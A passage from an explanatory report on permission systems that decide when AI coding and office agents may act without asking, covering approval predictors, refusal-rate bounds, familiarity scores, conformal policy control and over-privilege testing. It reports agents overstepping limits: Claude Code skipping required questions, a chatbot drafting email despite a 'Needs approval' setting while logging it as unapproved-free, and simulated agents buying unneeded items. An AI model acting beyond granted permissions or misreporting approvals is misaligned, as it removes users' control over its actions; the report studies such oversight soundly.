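| Person granted permission | 4,468 | 776 | 5,244 |
| Person refused permission | 352 | 1,967 | 2,319 |

The predictor was 85.1% accurate overall, but people had refused 352 of the 4,820 requests it would have granted, or about one in 14. It would have granted 15.2% of all the requests that people refused.

Wu and colleagues raised the accuracy to 94.4% by accepting only high-confidence predictions, which covered 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would decide 259 itself, get about 15 of those wrong, and leave the other 741 to the person.

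Without seeing any of a person's earlier decisions, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time. Granting every request would have been right 69.3% of the time, because people granted most requests, but it would have overridden every refusal, whereas the predictor overrode 30.6% of them. After seeing the person's decisions on one to four earlier questions, the predictor was right 77.7% of the time.

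The test leaves out the most difficult cases, in which the person had asked to be consulted again. Wu and colleagues used only the "always" and "never" answers, which on average made up 44.5% of a participant's decisions. A permission system should ideally recognise the remaining cases and ask, but the accuracy figures don't measure whether this one could.

Accuracy also varied between people and types of data. Every prediction was correct for 12.7% of people, but only 49.0% were correct for one person whose answers differed widely between areas of life. For payment details, the predictor was right 59.1% of the time, and most of its errors were refusals. It was too permissive about employment details and travel history, where it overrode 28.6% of refusals.

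Other people's answers are evidence of what someone would say, but they don't authorise anything on that person's behalf. When the collaborative-filtering model made a wrong suggestion, the language model still tended to follow it. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time, so a predictor that copies them well will also overshare.

Wu and colleagues studied data sharing in imagined situations and tested nothing like deleting a branch, but the method seems to carry over to other actions to some extent. When Sharma and colleagues used the predictor to judge tool calls, it left much less unneeded privilege open than a list of allowed tools did.

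### Hedwig: learning from each decision

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, apply prediction to a coding agent and update it after every answer. Their system, also called Hedwig, records approvals, refusals, corrections, changes to plans, test results and how carefully the developer reviews the work. It describes each proposed action by 13 numbers, including the size of the edit, how much of the project it could affect, the riskiness of that type of change, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and the agent's own confidence. A logistic regression combines them into a score:

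score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

Here the x's are the 13 numbers, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. The designers chose the starting weights with the help of made-up examples. Each time the developer approves or refuses something, Hedwig adjusts the weights slightly, and it keeps a separate set for each project.

Before calculating a score, Hedwig checks fixed limits, such as a ban on changing files in a certain folder. The score then leads to one of three outcomes:

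| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | The action goes ahead and appears only in the end-of-session summary |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | The action goes ahead, with a note for the developer to look at later |
| Below 0.20 | Hedwig asks first |

These thresholds are lenient. If the score is a good estimate of the chance that the developer would approve, Hedwig will go ahead with an action that the developer would refuse three times out of four, unless some other check stops it. A later note doesn't help much if nobody can undo the action, and Shukla and colleagues list as a limitation that Hedwig doesn't measure reversibility.

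To show how the weights adapt, they trained the system on 15 invented decisions for each of three imaginary developers. For the cautious developer, the weight on past refusals fell by 0.27. For an action with one standard deviation more refusals than average, that change alone would lower a score of 0.50 to 0.43, still far above the threshold for asking.

The weight on riskiness also seems to have moved the wrong way. The cautious developer refuses risky types of change, such as those that alter how other programs connect to the code. Yet the weight rose by 0.24, which by the paper's definition makes Hedwig more willing to approve such changes automatically. For the permissive developer, it fell by 0.33. Either the paper has the sign reversed or the classifier learned the opposite of what it should have.

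The weight on the agent's confidence increased for all three developers, so Hedwig became less likely to ask when the agent's confidence was high. This may reduce value errors if confident edits usually work, but it does not help prevent authorisation errors.

Shukla and colleagues also compared Hedwig with Claude Code in a small test. Each system completed two programming tasks involving 11 file changes in total. Hedwig had learned from 20 invented decisions by a cautious or a permissive developer, repeated three times, while Claude Code worked from written instructions describing the same preferences. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which changes needed a question.

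| Developer | Questions needed | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6, including all 4 needed | Asked 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 | Asked 0 |

Claude Code failed to ask about two changes even though its instructions explicitly told it to, which is some evidence for enforcing permissions outside the model. But Hedwig asked more often in both cases, so some of its advantage with the cautious developer may just come from asking more. The comparison had only one run per condition and no real developers, and Shukla and colleagues describe it as illustrative.

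Hedwig has a separate rule that skips the approval step for low-risk plans if a developer has approved at least 90% of past requests, on the assumption that they prefer fewer check-ins. The rule can't distinguish a developer who trusts the agent after careful review from one who clicks "approve" without reading. At Claude Code's 97% approval rate, the typical user would qualify. Signs of serious risk, such as security-sensitive files, still trigger the approval step, which limits the damage. But the rule could reinforce itself, because a developer who sees fewer plans has fewer chances to refuse one. Hedwig already records how carefully people review changes, so it could require evidence of attention before it asks less often.

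### An action with no past verdicts

These systems differ most in how they handle an agent's proposal that the developer has never ruled on. The comparison below describes them in terms of a support constraint. This is this report's inference, since none of the systems' designers use the term.

| System | Limit on the operating region | New type of action |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules | The stored patterns | Asks unless a pattern happens to match |
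| Conleash | The approved boundaries, as labelled by a language model | Asks unless the action's labels fit an approved boundary |
| Consequence categories | The categories the user has allowed, as labelled by a language model | Follows the rule for its category; asks if there is none or the label is uncertain |
| Wu and colleagues' predictor | None, apart from an optional confidence threshold | Predicts an answer; can ask if confidence is low |
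| Hedwig | Fixed limits that someone has written | Calculates a score; asks if it is below 0.20 or another check applies |

Suppose the developer tells the coding agent to clean up old branches, and the agent proposes to delete one from the shared server. With text rules, the agent asks for permission unless the developer has previously allowed every command that begins with `git push`. With Conleash, the developer's earlier approvals of feature-branch pushes cover writing to the server but not deleting from it, so the agent asks for permission, provided the language model labels the deletion correctly. The category system's safety here depends on whether the label reflects the tool's ability to delete.

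A predictor like Wu and colleagues' would answer even though the record contains no similar case. Its language model might classify deletion as risky and refuse. But the model generates its own confidence score, which doesn't measure how far the request is from anything the developer has approved. Hedwig would calculate a score from the 13 features. The lack of past approvals should lower the score, but the lack of past refusals should raise it, and high agent confidence or a seemingly small change could raise it further. Whether Hedwig asked the developer would depend on the features' weights, unless the developer had already forbidden deleting branches.

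A predictor's operating region can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. In Hedwig, all actions in a project share 13 weights. If the developer approves several large edits to test files, the weight on edit size also changes for every other file, and an unrelated action may cross a threshold. In Conleash, an approval adds only the boundary that the user picked.

A system could combine the two methods so that prediction never expands what the agent may do without asking. The agent would always ask before crossing an approved boundary. Within the boundaries, the predictor could add a question when it predicted a refusal, for example because the current task is unlike those for which the developer gave the approval. A wrong prediction would then cause an unnecessary prompt, or leave the agent doing something that an approved boundary already covered. The drawback is that only the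 boundaries would reduce the number of prompts. In Li and colleagues' user study, they covered 41.9% of tool calls.

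## Measuring the region where the agent may act alone

An overseer who lets an agent act alone needs some idea of how often it will do something they would have refused. They can estimate this roughly from the approval record for kinds of request the agent has already made.

### How much a clean record proves

The developer approved all 600 test runs, but the true refusal rate could still be above zero. If the rate were p, the chance of 600 approvals in a row would be (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 0.5%, so the refusal rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. For any record without refusals, dividing 3 by the number of requests gives approximately the 95% upper limit on the refusal rate.

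If the developer has refused some requests, the calculation uses the chance of seeing that many refusals or fewer:

| Request | Refused | Observed rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 0 of 600 | 0% | 0.5% |
| Edit a source file | 10 of 300 | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Install a package | 8 of 80 | 10% | 17% |
| Push to a feature branch | 1 of 12 | 8.3% | 34% |
| Push to the main branch | 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% |
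| Delete a remote branch | 0 of 0 | None | 100% |

The developer refused installs slightly more often than feature-branch pushes, but the bound for pushes is twice as high because there were only 12 of them.

The bounds assume that verdicts are independent. Suppose the 600 test runs took place in 30 sessions, and the developer decided once per session and repeated that answer for every run. The record then contains only 30 independent verdicts, and the bound rises from 0.5% to 9.5%.

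A low refusal rate also doesn't mean a low rate of danger, because people approve some dangerous requests. If the developer catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, a refusal rate below 0.5% shows only that fewer than 3.7% of requests are dangerous (0.5% divided by 0.136). At the 5% catch rate seen late in sessions, that limit rises to 10%. To show that fewer than 0.5% of requests are dangerous, a developer with the 13.6% catch rate would have to approve about 4,400 test runs without a refusal. These figures use the testers' catch rates, but the developer could measure their own by planting dangerous requests.

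### How often something new turns up

Deleting a remote branch has a bound of 100%, which is correct but useless. It is more useful to know how often the agent will propose something it has never proposed before. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces to Good and Turing's cryptographic work during the Second World War. Ecologists and linguists also use it to estimate how much of a population their samples have missed. The formula is

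chance that the next request is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (total requests)

If 20 types of request appear exactly once among 1,000 requests, the estimated chance that the next request is of a new type is 2%. This works because, if one request were removed from the record, the other 999 would lack its type only if that type had appeared once, which is true of 20 of the 1,000 requests. At a rate of 2%, an agent that makes 50 requests a day has about a 64% chance of proposing something new on any given day.

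The estimate depends a lot on what counts as a type. In the example's table, five types have at least one request and none has exactly one, so the estimate would be 0%, even though the agent is about to propose deleting a remote branch. If every combination of command, file and project state counts as its own type, nearly every request is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. The 2% figure would come from a grouping between these two, such as by command and by what the request affects.

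*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimate to use distances instead of types. The extended estimate is the share of recorded points that lie farther than a chosen distance r from all the others. If an agent asks whenever nothing in its record lies within r of its current situation, much like under Plaut and colleagues' rule, this share predicts how often it will ask.

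A thousand requests give only a rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for n requests. For 1,000 requests, that is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, larger than the 2% estimate itself. Reducing it to half a point would take about 24,500 requests. The error should be smaller when a few common types dominate, as test runs and edits do here, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator is consistent for every possible distribution. It also warns against assuming that unseen types have zero probability.

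All this assumes that requests come independently from an unchanging source. A new project or a new model breaks that assumption, and the share of new requests could rise suddenly. The estimate also doesn't predict which new types will appear or how dangerous they will be.

### Scoring how familiar a request is

A *familiarity score* is computed for each request, whereas Good–Turing estimates a single rate for the whole stream of requests. One simple score is the distance to the nearest recorded request. Another comes from a density model, which fits a probability distribution to the record and treats improbable requests as unfamiliar. A third is how much several trained predictors disagree about the request.

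Researchers usually judge such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every bad case above every good one gives 1.

*DistAL* (2026) compared several scores as predictors of failure in robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action. Distance to the nearest training examples worked better than a Gaussian density model, which reached 0.71 with the same image features. The choice of features mattered at least as much. With image features taken after the language model had processed them, the average fell to 0.57, and on one benchmark it was 0.31, much worse than guessing.

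For agents that use software tools, the best evidence comes from Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their agent handled simulated airline and retail customers. They recorded the model's internal activations just before each action, and used 64 successful runs to work out what was normal. A new run's score was the distance from normal of its most unusual step. On 660 runs, the scores for detecting failure were:

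| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance between internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance between texts | 0.551 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.433 |

Simply counting steps scored higher than comparing the text and fairly close to using the activations. A statistical correction for transcript length lowered the activations' score to 0.679. The text score was also unstable, dropping from 0.805 in an earlier set of runs to 0.547 when a different model wrote the simulated customer's lines.

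The internal state of a language model was therefore the best signal for the customer-service agent, while features taken after the language model were the worst for the robots. The tasks and measurements differ too much to say why. A designer can't assume that a score that works for one agent will work for another. Naagarajan and Streif also say that their reference runs no longer apply when the agent changes.

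Length can also make a poor score look good. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested distance scores on text fed to small language models. One score separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. The score had mostly been measuring length. An approval record could easily have the same problem, because long shell commands tend to be rarer and more complicated than short ones.

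Distance can even rank cases backwards. Saghir measured how far tweets lay from a reference set of normal ones. On hate speech, distance scored only 0.444, while a classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.644 with the same features. The average position of the hateful tweets was farther from the reference, but they were packed closely together, while the normal tweets were widely scattered.

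For example, suppose approved requests lie at −2 and 2 on a line and refused ones all lie at 1. The centre of the approved requests is 0, so every approved request is 2 away from it and every refused one is only 1 away. A score based on distance from the centre would therefore rate the refused requests as more familiar. Distance to the nearest approved request would rank these requests correctly, but on a test with ironic tweets, Saghir found that distance to the ten nearest neighbours also ranked cases backwards. In ten other evaluations, however, five scores were better than guessing and five were inconclusive.

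Evidence on disagreement among predictors comes mostly from work on robots, such as that of Menda and colleagues. *DiscoUQ* (2026) argues that for groups of language-model agents, both the content of a disagreement and the number of votes on each side are informative. This seems right for permissions, where one predictor's objection that an action can't be undone should outweigh three votes to approve. *DiscoUQ* also notes that language models' self-reported confidence tends to be too high. The permission predictor from Wu and colleagues relies on this kind of confidence, so its high-confidence predictions need checking against real verdicts.

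Even a detector with a decent AUROC raises many false alarms when failures are rare. If Naagarajan and Streif's detector is allowed to flag 10% of good runs, only a quarter of its alerts are real when 5% of runs fail. When 1% fail, only 6% are real. In 1,000 runs with ten failures, it would catch about six of them and raise about 99 false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people review first. If the agent instead had to stop and ask at every alert, its overseer would soon be as tired as before.

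The reference should contain only approved requests, with a separate check for nearby refusals. If it contained every past request, the eight refused pushes to the main branch would count as familiar. Careless approvals would still get into it, but they may do limited damage, since the activation score remained useful when about 30% of the supposedly successful runs were failures.

### Turning a stated risk into a limit

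A familiarity score still needs a cut-off, and an overseer can more easily decide that they should object to at most 5% of the agent's actions than judge whether a distance of 0.3 is safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn such a percentage into a limit on the agent's behaviour.

The method starts with a safe policy, whose violation rate people already accept, and a new policy trained to perform better. It then finds how far the agent can move towards the new policy while keeping the average violation rate within the stated tolerance. *Conformal* methods use held-back data to set a threshold, without assuming that the underlying model is correct.

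In a made-up example, the developer asks the coding agent to tidy up local branches. The old policy deletes only merged branches (whose work is already in the main branch) 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it also deletes old unmerged ones. The new policy deletes unmerged branches 60% of the time because that frees more space. The developer will tolerate objectionable deletions in 5% of tasks.

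1. Run the old policy and record what happens. In 1,000 tasks held back for calibration, it deleted only merged branches 900 times, with no objections. It also deleted unmerged branches 100 times, and the developer objected to 20 of those. The old policy's violation rate is 2%.
2. Calculate each action's *likelihood ratio*, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This is 40%/90% = 0.44 for deleting only merged branches and 60%/10% = 6 for deleting unmerged ones too.
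3. Choose a cap β and limit each action's probability to β times its old probability. The capped policy is proportional to min(π_new, β · π_old), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Estimate the capped policy's violation rate by reweighting the 1,000 recorded tasks. If the capped policy deletes unmerged branches twice as often as the old one did, each of those records counts double. As a precaution, add one imaginary task with the worst possible result and the largest possible weight.
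5. Start with the smallest β and raise it until the estimate exceeds 5%, then use the last value that passed.

The search would go like this:

| β | Share of tasks that delete unmerged branches | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (old policy) | 10% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 1.25 | 23.8% | 4.99% |
| 1.5 | 27.3% | 5.7% (stop) |
| 6 (new policy) | 60% | 12.5% |

The agent therefore uses β = 1.25. It can apply the cap without retraining by using *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from the new policy and always accepts it if it deletes only merged branches. If the action also deletes unmerged branches, the agent accepts it with probability 1.25 × 10%/60%, or 21%, and otherwise draws again. The accepted actions have exactly the shares in the table.

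The direction of the search matters. A designer who estimated the risk of many policies and picked the boldest one that looked safe would tend to pick one whose risk the data happened to understate. Prinster and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring every smaller β to pass as well. They prove that

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where α is the tolerance, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration record were replaced. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the bound is 5.95%. The proof uses exact weights, which take too long to calculate when data come from many rounds of changing policies. The practical version approximates them, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

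### What the three experiments found

The first experiment tested a related method that sets a threshold on a model's output without changing the model's policy. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to several thousand medical questions, already split into separate claims marked true or false. The method removed claims with low confidence scores to keep the average share of false claims below a target. This is difficult because removing claims can raise the share that is false. If an answer has ten claims, one of them false, and the filter removes five true ones, the share rises from 10% to 20%. Across 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, the method kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as two older methods.

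The second experiment did control a policy. A learner chose which records to add to its training data from three datasets, on robot-arm movement, aircraft-wing noise and medical spending. It started with 48 records and chose ten more, one at a time. Prinster and colleagues had marked some records as off limits, mostly unusual ones, which a learner looking for informative data would prefer. With a tolerance of 20%, the controlled learner stayed within the limit and its prediction error fell. In some cases it was more accurate than the uncontrolled learner by the end.

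In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters tried to improve strings of 32 symbols under rules that made some strings invalid. The task is an artificial stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without control, the share of invalid strings soon passed 80%. Conformal policy control kept the share near the level the experimenters set. When they set it above 60%, the final results were slightly better than with no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

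These results support the claim that the method keeps average violations near a chosen level. But the two experiments that controlled a policy used tolerances of 20% and 60%, and no overseer would let a coding agent do something objectionable in a fifth of its actions. Keeping the rate at 0.1% would take far more calibration data, since 1,000 records would contain only about one violation at that rate.

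### Using the method with approvals

Prinster and colleagues' method requires observed violations. They don't discuss permissions, but an approval record meets this requirement because each refusal is an observed violation, even though the action never ran. The developer refused 27 of 1,000 proposals, so the agent's existing policy has a refusal rate of 2.7%. The tolerance can't be lower than that unless the developer starts from a more careful policy.

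Missed violations weaken this limit just as they weakened the count bounds. If only 13.6% of violations are caught, a policy calibrated to a 1% rate of caught violations could have a true violation rate of about 7.4%.

The method also needs the probability of each action under both policies. A language model can calculate the probability of a particular piece of text, but the probability of a command is harder to calculate, because many different texts lead to the same command and agents often write a long chain of reasoning first. Companies that rent access to another company's model may not see the probabilities. The environment, or at least the mix of tasks, must also be stable. If the developer moves to a project where unmerged branches hold more valuable work, the 1,000 old records no longer give the right violation rate, and someone has to calibrate again.

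Like safe policy improvement, the method limits only the average. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular situation.

A language model gives almost every command at least a small probability. Overseers should like that the cap, with β = 1.25, prevents an action that was one in a million under the old policy from becoming common.

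### Asking about actions the agent never proposed

The measurements so far depend on what the agent has done, so they can miss permissions that are open but that the agent hasn't used, such as everything the developer's `python:*` rule allows beyond running tests. Sharma and colleagues built a tool, Ajar, to find these. It makes up tool calls, most of which never run, and records whether a permission system would allow each one.

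Ajar uses tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with known solutions. In one, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and change the rent payment to match. The solution has three calls: read the notice, list the scheduled payments and update the right one. At each point in the solution, Ajar gives the permission system the next call the task needs, along with calls the task doesn't need, such as checking the account balance or changing the payment to the wrong amount. The 97 tasks produced 10,471 tests.

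Two scores summarise the answers. *Sufficiency* is the average share of a task's required calls that the system allows. *Over-privilege leakage* is the share of unneeded calls it allows, weighted by potential harm:

| Unneeded call | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible and affects only the user, such as reading a file | 1 |
| Reversible but affects someone else | 3 |
| Irreversible but affects only the user | 9 |
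| Irreversible and affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

Suppose a system faces four unneeded calls whose weights add up to 32: two reads, one reversible change that affects a colleague, and one payment. If it allows only the reads, its leakage is 2/32, or 6%. If it allows only the payment, its leakage is 27/32, or 84%, even though it has allowed fewer calls. Evaluating a system requires both leakage and sufficiency, because refusing everything gives zero leakage and allowing everything gives perfect sufficiency.

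Sharma and colleagues tested five systems, including Wu and colleagues' permission predictor. They ran the predictor once with no information about the user and once with a history of past decisions:

| System | Leakage | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100% | 100% |
| Allow any call to the tools the task needs | 35.5% | 100% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured |
| Permission predictor without history | 8.1% | 96.1% |
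| Permission predictor with history | 2.2% | 87.7% |
| Allow only the exact calls in the solution | 0.2% | 91% |

Adding history cut the predictor's leakage by almost three quarters, but it also made the predictor block more calls that the tasks needed. It allowed every required call in 82 of 92 tasks without history and in only 64 with it. The reduction in leakage would probably be smaller with real users. AgentDojo has none, so the researchers built the history from Ajar's correct answers for other tasks. A real developer's record would be less consistent, and would reflect what the developer tolerates as well as what each task needs.

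The same predictor was less reliable when a smaller model made the decisions. Without history, its leakage rose to 12.9% and its sufficiency fell to 82.2%. Even with the same model and identical input, two runs gave different verdicts on 7% to 8% of calls. The region where such an agent may act alone therefore has no fixed boundary, because the agent might have to ask about a call today and be free to make the same call tomorrow.

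Leakage also doesn't predict how useful a system is. Progent and AC4A, which both write access rules for each task, leaked 10.3% and 11.1%. The agent completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A.

As in the comparison with Conleash, auto mode scores poorly partly because it aims to block dangerous actions rather than those that are merely unneeded. When every unneeded call has the same weight, its leakage rises from 30.1% to 53.7%, so it allowed mild unneeded calls more readily than serious ones. It reduced task completion by only 3.4 percentage points.

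What a task needs is different from what a user permits. The tenant in the example, for instance, would probably not mind the agent checking the account balance. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the rules Ajar uses to construct its calls. Ajar also takes the details of those calls mostly from the simulated environment, so it can't detect a permission that matters only for a file or recipient the environment doesn't contain.

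To adapt the idea to an approval record, a designer could generate requests close to the developer's usual work, see which ones the permission system allows, and ask the developer about a sample. The sample should include many tasks. Sharma and colleagues found that their leakage estimates barely changed after the first quarter of each task's tests, because tests from the same task tend to repeat the same mistake.

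### What a full measurement would report

The share of a fixed pool of test requests that the system allows is a more practical measure of the operating region than an exact size. An exact size is usually meaningless, since permission to edit any file in a folder covers an unlimited number of edits. If the system allows 400 of 1,000 test requests, and 250 of those are close to something the developer approved, the other 150 show how far it is extrapolating. Running the same pool again after each update would show whether the region had grown.

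The report should then give the evidence for each part of the region separately, along with an estimate of harm. Suppose the coding agent may now act alone on four kinds of request and makes them as often as before. Multiplying the number of requests by the upper bound on the refusal rate gives a cautious estimate of unwanted actions, and Ajar's weights turn that into a rough harm score. The weight of 9 for installs assumes that a package can do something irreversible to the developer's machine:

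| Part of the region | Past approvals | Unwanted actions per 1,000 requests, at most | Weight | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 600 of 600 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Edit a source file | 290 of 300 | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| Install a package | 72 of 80 | 14 | 9 | 126 |
| Push to a feature branch | 11 of 12 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

This table has no row for new types of request, so their rate should appear beside it. The Good–Turing estimate of that rate is 2%, or about 20 of the next 1,000 requests. These requests add nothing to the harm score if the agent asks about them, but they add an unknown amount if it acts without asking.

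The weights are debatable, and the bounds cover only actions the developer would refuse, not dangerous ones they would approve by mistake. Still, installs make up 8% of the requests and about 80% of the total harm score. If the agent went back to asking about every install, the total would fall from 158 to 32, but this would add 80 questions per 1,000 requests.

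## Showing the region to overseers and revising it

A developer who would accept 80 extra questions to get fewer unwanted installs must first know that the agent is allowed to install packages without asking. Salerno and colleagues found that people also care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. An overseer therefore needs a summary of the operating region that separates what people approved from what the system has added.

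For the coding agent, the summary might look like the table below. As in earlier examples, the 290 approved edits covered 100 files, all 72 approved installs ran in a disposable container, and the eight refused installs would have changed the developer's laptop. Suppose also that the source folder holds 500 files and the developer works in two repositories.

| Request | Alone? | Approved so far | Added by extrapolation | Refusal rate, at most | Since last review |
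|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | Yes | 600 runs | Runs after the test files change | 0.5% | No change |
| Edit a source file | Yes | 290 edits to 100 files | The other 400 files | 5.6% | 40 new files |
| Install in the container | Yes | 72 installs | Packages not used before | 4% | Split from laptop installs |
| Install on the laptop | Ask | 0 of 8 | Nothing | 100% | Now asks |
| Push to a feature branch | Yes | 11 pushes in one repository | The second repository | 34% | New |
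| Push to the main branch | Ask | 0 of 8 | Nothing | 100% | No change |
| Delete a remote branch | Ask | Never requested | Nothing | No verdicts | No change |

The refusal rates apply only to requests like those in the record, so the 34% for pushes cannot be used for the second repository. Splitting the installs also cut the upper bound on their refusal rate from 17% to 4%. Searching a record for splits that leave no refusals will turn up some by chance, so the developer should confirm that the container was the reason for the difference. Adding a column for whether the action can be undone and a link to a log of what the agent did would provide the rest of what Salerno and colleagues' participants wanted.

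### What current systems show

Michael and Roesner divide a permission system into three parts: how the user specifies a policy, how the software derives its internal policy from that, and how it enforces the internal policy. Users mostly see only the specification. Five of the 21 proposals give users no way to specify a policy. Six accept ordinary language, five offer a fixed menu such as "always", "once" and "never", and the others use security labels, structured rules or program code.

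In seven of the proposals, AI predicts the policy from the user's request, the context or past decisions, and in four it translates the user's wording into a policy (one system does both). The rules in force may therefore differ from what the user had in mind, and a screen that repeats the user's words would hide the difference.

Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two update their policies from the user's decisions but provide no way to prevent or reverse the updates.

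Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These did better at letting people change permissions, but they were less open about how they applied them:

- The Claude chatbot has a setting called "Needs approval". With it switched on, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and its log marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.
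- In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users could not withdraw access to a folder within a session. Old sessions kept their permissions when reopened.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings. It opened Gmail freely, although ordinary chat required approval for that.
- OpenAI's Codex had a visible switch for automated review, off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in the session at once.

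Michael and Roesner could not inspect the products' code, and the companies may have fixed these problems since. The Claude case still shows that an "Ask" in the second column of the table above is useful only if it comes from the component that enforces the rule, and the developer can check it against the log.

### When people write the rules themselves

Overseers could avoid extrapolation by drawing the region themselves. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 11 actions the tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

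One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and passed ten on to the group, including all seven that overreached. The third group first wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule, as described earlier, for each of four categories, such as spending money.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
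| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected from overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than those with automated review, though the 14.5-point gap was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions and felt about equally in control.

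Most of the overreaching actions that went ahead did so because people approved them when prompted. The 35 rule-writers faced 245 overreaching actions between them. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them, so 148 overreaching actions went ahead.

It isn't clear why the rule-writers approved so much. Part of the reason is selection, since people who firmly objected to a category could choose "never" and so had no prompt to refuse. But selection can't explain the overall result, which counts the actions that "never" blocked. The extra rule-writers recruited after the random assignment don't seem to explain it either, because the gaps were larger among the first 94 participants. Perhaps people relaxed once they had set some rules, but the study did not test that.

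Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", and only 26 settled a decision in advance (10 "allow" and 16 "never"). Coarse categories explain some of this, because spending money covered both the airport ride people needed and the lounge pass they didn't. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where every action that day was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing they needed, though they didn't know that when they wrote the rules. Participants had also judged two examples in each category before writing their rules. In 22 cases someone answered "allow" to both or "never" to both, but they wrote the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

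A developer asked to define the operating region from scratch will therefore probably mark most actions "ask". That is safe only if they read the prompts. Yan suggests showing people typical actions that a rule would cover, with an estimate of how many prompts it would cause. The system could also detect repeated decisions and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. For the coding agent, this could be "Allow installs inside the container? You approved 72 of 72." Reviewing proposed rules seems a better job for a person than writing them from scratch, though nobody in the study tried it, and carelessly approving a rule does more damage than carelessly approving one command. The experiment also covered a single scripted day with no real money or data at stake, so developers working on their own projects might behave differently.

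### Rules, examples and maps

Written rules show the region most directly because the text a person reads can be the same text the software enforces. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for agents that stores permissions as a tree of folders. Each folder or file has one of five settings, from "allow" to "deny", which it inherits from its nearest parent unless it has its own. The developer could allow edits under `src` but add a "deny" for the password file inside it. Only the user can change the tree, so the agent cannot approve its own requests.

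People can misunderstand even readable rules when the rules interact. *AC4A* (2026) describes a permission manager that lists every grant, lets the user remove any grant, and logs which one allowed or blocked each access. But if two grants overlap, removing one may change nothing, and the user has to notice this. The order in which software applies its rules also matters. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that runs a model as an agent, points out that if a single function contains all the checks, a reviewer has to read the whole function to learn which rule takes precedence. One safeguard it describes is that no later layer may turn a refusal or an "ask" into an "allow".

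Examples near the boundary can reveal mistakes that a rule hides. Under a rule for feature-branch pushes, the display might list three commands:

- `git push origin fix-1`: goes ahead
- `git push --force origin fix-1`: asks (this can overwrite a colleague's changes)
- `git push origin :fix-1`: asks (this deletes the branch)

If the last line were "goes ahead", the developer would spot the problem faster than by studying the pattern `git push origin`. The weakness is that a person or program has to come up with the revealing example.

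When a trained model sets the region, there may be no rules to print. Environmental scientists have a similar problem. They train models on field samples and then colour in a map of a whole continent, including places unlike any they sampled. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose blanking out those places. What remains is the *area of applicability*, where the model's error should be about the same as in its tests. The method works like this:

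1. Put the input variables on a common scale and give more weight to those the model relies on.
2. Measure the distance from each new place to the nearest sample, and divide by the average distance between samples. The result is the *dissimilarity index*.
3. Calculate the same index for each sample, using only samples outside its own test group. The value that 95% of them fall below becomes the cut-off.
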